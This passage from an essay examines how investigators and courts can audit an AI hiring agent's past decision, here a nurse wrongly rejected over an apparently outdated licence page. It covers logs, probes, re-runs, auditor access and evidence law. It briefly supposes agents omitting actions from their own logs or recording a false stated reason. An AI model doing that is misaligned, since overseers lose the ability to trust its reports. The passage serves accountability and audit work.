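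When the hospital rents the model, it has the nurse's transcript but the supplier has the weights, so neither can do the analysis alone. The supplier could run it, but would then be judging its own product. An investigator could reduce this risk by mixing the nurse's transcript with a hundred others whose licence status only the investigator knows. The supplier would return a probe score for each, and the investigator could check how many scores were correct before relying on the nurse's. A proof system like Sable could in principle be extended to certify that the activations came from the right model.

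As with a re-run, none of this is possible once the supplier has deleted the version of the model that rejected her.

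## Judging whether the evidence is enough

An investigator who has logs, re-runs and probe scores still has to decide whether they establish the claim in dispute. If the investigator chooses the standard after seeing the results, they can make almost any result meet it.

### Fixing the claim before looking

Zhao borrows a remedy from assurance work, in which accountants check an organisation's statement against agreed criteria. Before reading any records, the auditor writes down four things:

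- the policy that the claim refers to, and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes each of them
- the rule that turns those records into a verdict

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that an action covered by the claim broke the policy. It is "supported" if they show that no action is missing and that every action complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

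In Zhao's constructed example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, under a policy that a person must approve the recipient and the attachment in advance. A separate authorization server records approvals, and the firm's mail gateway records deliveries. One email went to a press address after someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for another hour, so Zhao treats the compliance of an email from that hour as undecidable. Zhao warns against calling that email a violation, because someone may have approved it, and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

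### What agents add

Zhao's proofs rest on a simple argument. If two histories leave exactly the same records, an auditor who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, "supported" would be wrong in one and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

With agents, such pairs of histories are easy to construct. Suppose a hospital claims that its agent checked the register, and a recruiter approved the result, before every rejection in April. Zhao's three extra conditions would apply as follows:

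1. *Coverage.* Someone other than the agent and the team that runs it must keep a record that would reveal any missing rejection. Otherwise, the agent could have rejected one more applicant without a check and left her out of the log, which would look the same.
2. *Authorization.* An independent record must show that the recruiter approved each particular rejection. If only the agent records approvals, its log could be identical whether or not the recruiter ever saw the applicant's name.
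3. *Completeness as well as integrity.* Signatures and hash chains remain valid if the agent never logged a rejection, so they cannot support the claim by themselves.

One rejection without a check is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it means accounting for every rejection.

The proofs assume that independent writers are accurate, and that the agent's team may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues made an agent's software add a sentence that the model never produced. Zhao has not yet tested the procedure on real records.

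### The verdict on the nurse's rejection

The claim that the agent took the nurse's licence to be expired concerns one decision and an internal state, so the investigator has to adapt the procedure by fixing the meaning of "took to be expired" instead of fixing a policy. The thresholds in the table are illustrative, and others would be defensible if the investigator set them before seeing any scores.

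| Element | Entry for the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the agent rejected her, a state in the model had the value "expired", and the rejection depended on it |
| Scope | The run that began at 09:14:02 on 14 April |
| Records and writers | The text the model processed, including the register page (the hospital's software, checked against the supplier's copy); the model's weights (the supplier) |
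| Supported if | Just before "Reject", the probe for "expired" gives at least 0.8 and the probe for "status unknown" at most 0.2. Removing the "expired" direction cuts the rejection rate by at least 50 points, and removing a random direction changes it by at most 5 |
| Contradicted if | The probes have passed their control tests, and either the "expired" probe gives at most 0.2 or removing its direction changes the rejection rate by at most 5 points |
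| Undecidable if | Any other result, or a required record is missing |

With the full record, the probe for "expired" gives 0.90. Suppose the probe for "status unknown" gives 0.10. Removing the "expired" direction cuts rejections from 186 to 52 out of 200, a drop of 67 percentage points. Suppose removing a random direction leaves 184. The verdict is then "supported". The record also shows that the page came from the hospital's copy of 25 March, so the error came from the monthly updates, not the model's reading. This verdict is less certain than one from Zhao's proofs, because a probe can be wrong even after it has passed its tests.

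Now suppose that the hospital's log lacks the page that the look-up returned. It still shows a successful look-up and the words "Reject: licence expired", but the investigator cannot rebuild the text that the model processed, so cannot recompute its activations. The claim is true if the agent read an outdated page or misread a current one, but false if it received no record or rejected her for a gap in her employment. Any of these four histories could have left the same log, so the verdict changes to "undecidable". If the model's supplier kept a copy of the request, the investigator could recover the page from it and restore the original verdict.

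The surviving record is still some evidence that the agent received the old page. The agent rejects the nurse in 93% of runs with the old page and 19% with the current one. If it received one of these two pages, and each was equally likely beforehand, the probability that it received the old page, given the rejection, is 0.93/(0.93 + 0.19), or 83%. A civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities might accept this, but it would still have to establish how the agent interpreted the page.

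The nurse may not need to prove what the agent took to be true. The register's dated history shows that her licence was valid on 14 April, and the hospital's log shows that the agent gave an expired licence as its reason. Together, these records support the claim that the stated reason was false, even without the page.

### What each method needs

| Method | Received | Held | Used | Access needed |
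|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decision record | Yes | Only if the system labels its states, as Uber's did | The rule and the stated reason | The operator's log and an independent one |
| Unchanged re-run | No | No | No, only how typical the decision was | The same version, with the recorded inputs and settings |
| Cryptographic proof | The text the model processed | No | No | The supplier's cooperation from the start |
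| Counterfactual test | No | No | Yes, usually as a rate over many runs | Queries to the same version, and the recorded inputs |
| Attribution scores | No | No | Unreliable for complex models | Many queries to the same version |
| Written reasoning, edited and re-run | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes | The full transcript, and a way to resume the run |
| Explanation requested afterwards | No | No | No | Queries |
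| Probe | No | Yes, if it passes its control tests | Only if the investigator also removes what it found | Weights and the full transcript |
| Text readout of activations | No | A lead to check by other means | No | Weights and the full transcript |

Which of these methods an auditor can use often depends on their access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and activations. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, documentation and training data.

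Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because no finite number of them covers every input. They also don't let an auditor study a system's parts separately. If the hospital's agent ignores a licence number, queries alone may not show whether the model overlooked it or other software removed it first. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' political views. Queries that find no pandering show only that the model did not pander in the cases tested. It is stronger evidence against pandering if a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal.

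*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that auditors may need more than queries, but defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works whatever a system's internal design, and according to the paper, the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee is of limited use for a past decision, because the supplier may have changed or retired the version that made it.

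Casper and colleagues focus on a model's general risks and do not list logs of individual decisions among the things auditors need. For a past decision, auditors need the log first, because it can show that the system was given an outdated page even if nobody inspects the model's internals.

Developers worry that auditors could leak their weights or trade secrets. To prevent this, an interface could run an auditor's tests on the developer's servers without releasing the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, and Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. An interface would suit the nurse's case, since the investigator needs only to read activations at a few positions and change them in one direction.

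### Reasons given at the time

When US courts review a federal agency's action, they judge it on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes describes this rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *SEC v. Chenery* and restated in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. An agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not add a new one. Otherwise, people who challenge a decision would have to argue against reasons that kept changing.

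The rule does not bind a private hospital. If it did, a hospital that had rejected the nurse for an expired licence could not cite a gap in her employment instead once she proved the licence was valid. An explanation that the agent wrote months later should not count as elaboration either.

But the rule does not ensure that the original reason was the real one. Suppose the nurse's licence had expired, and the agent recorded this as its reason but actually rejected her because of the gap. A court would review, and probably accept, a reason that had played no part in the decision.

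An Australian rule that Brandes quotes would reveal more. Under it, where a law requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. For the nurse, the finding would be that her licence had expired on 31 March, and the evidence would be a copy of the register saved on 25 March. Anyone who read both dates could see that she might have renewed it after the copy was saved.

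### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer's document to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section on the Law Commission's advice. If someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working properly.

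The Post Office's Horizon prosecutions show how hard that first step can be. Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office used figures from its Horizon accounting software to secure convictions of more than 700 people who ran its branches, over shortfalls that the software had generated. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the company knew that Horizon had bugs its users could not see, but did not tell the people it prosecuted, who could point to the shortfalls but not explain them. A court found in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable, and Parliament passed an act in 2024 to quash the remaining convictions.

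The presumption that a computer was "operating correctly" suits language models even less. An agent that misreads a valid licence may be running exactly the software its developer intended, on a computer with no fault. Even if the presumption were justified, it would not help establish whether "licence expired" was true.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence between January and April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords amendment in March 2026 that would have abolished the presumption. The amendment would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it after the minister indicated,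 according to Lord Arbuthnot, that she preferred to address the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot also cited a letter from the minister describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal justice there had not stopped functioning.

### The proposed American rule

In US federal courts, an expert witness's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party could avoid this test by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Its revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

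In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. At a hearing on 15 October, panellists struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

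A rule like the committee's draft would help the nurse if the hospital tried to use an explanation that its agent wrote months after rejecting her, because an expert could hardly show that it is reliable. The rule probably would not cover the original "Reject: licence expired" if the hospital offered it only to show what the agent had decided. The rule could also hurt her, because she would ordinarily need an expert before she could rely on an AI-written description of the model's activations. Critics quoted in National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* warn that expensive experts would favour litigants with more money.

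### Who should lose when the evidence runs out

Unlike an auditor, a court cannot leave the nurse's claim undecided and must rule against one side. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information.

Operators can argue that a gap in the records does not prove a mistake, because the hospital may have lost the page by accident or deleted it lawfully. They can also argue that a duty to prove every system reliable in every case could overload the courts, since the Ministry of Justice notes that computer evidence is common in prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences. The withdrawn Lords amendment largely answers this objection, because it would have required the court to examine reliability only when someone raised a reasonable challenge.

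The affected person's strongest argument is that the operator chose which records to keep. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that in the Horizon cases, the party without access to the system had to identify the fault. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system.

The rule for deciding cases with inconclusive evidence also affects operators' incentive to keep records. Suppose 100 rejected applicants complain, and full records would prove 30 of them right. If complainants lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive, a hospital that keeps full records loses 30 cases, while one that keeps none could lose none. If operators lose instead, the hospital without records loses all 100, including 70 in which it was right.

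The fairest rule would put the loss on whoever could easily have kept the missing record. A register page takes up almost no space, and only the hospital and its suppliers could have saved it. If the nurse complains in time and the page is gone, the court should assume that it was out of date unless the hospital can show otherwise. The hospital should not automatically lose because nobody can establish what the model represented, since the tools for that are still immature and the supplier may be the only one with the weights. Without that evidence, her claim about what the agent took to be true would be weaker, but she could still win on the outdated page.
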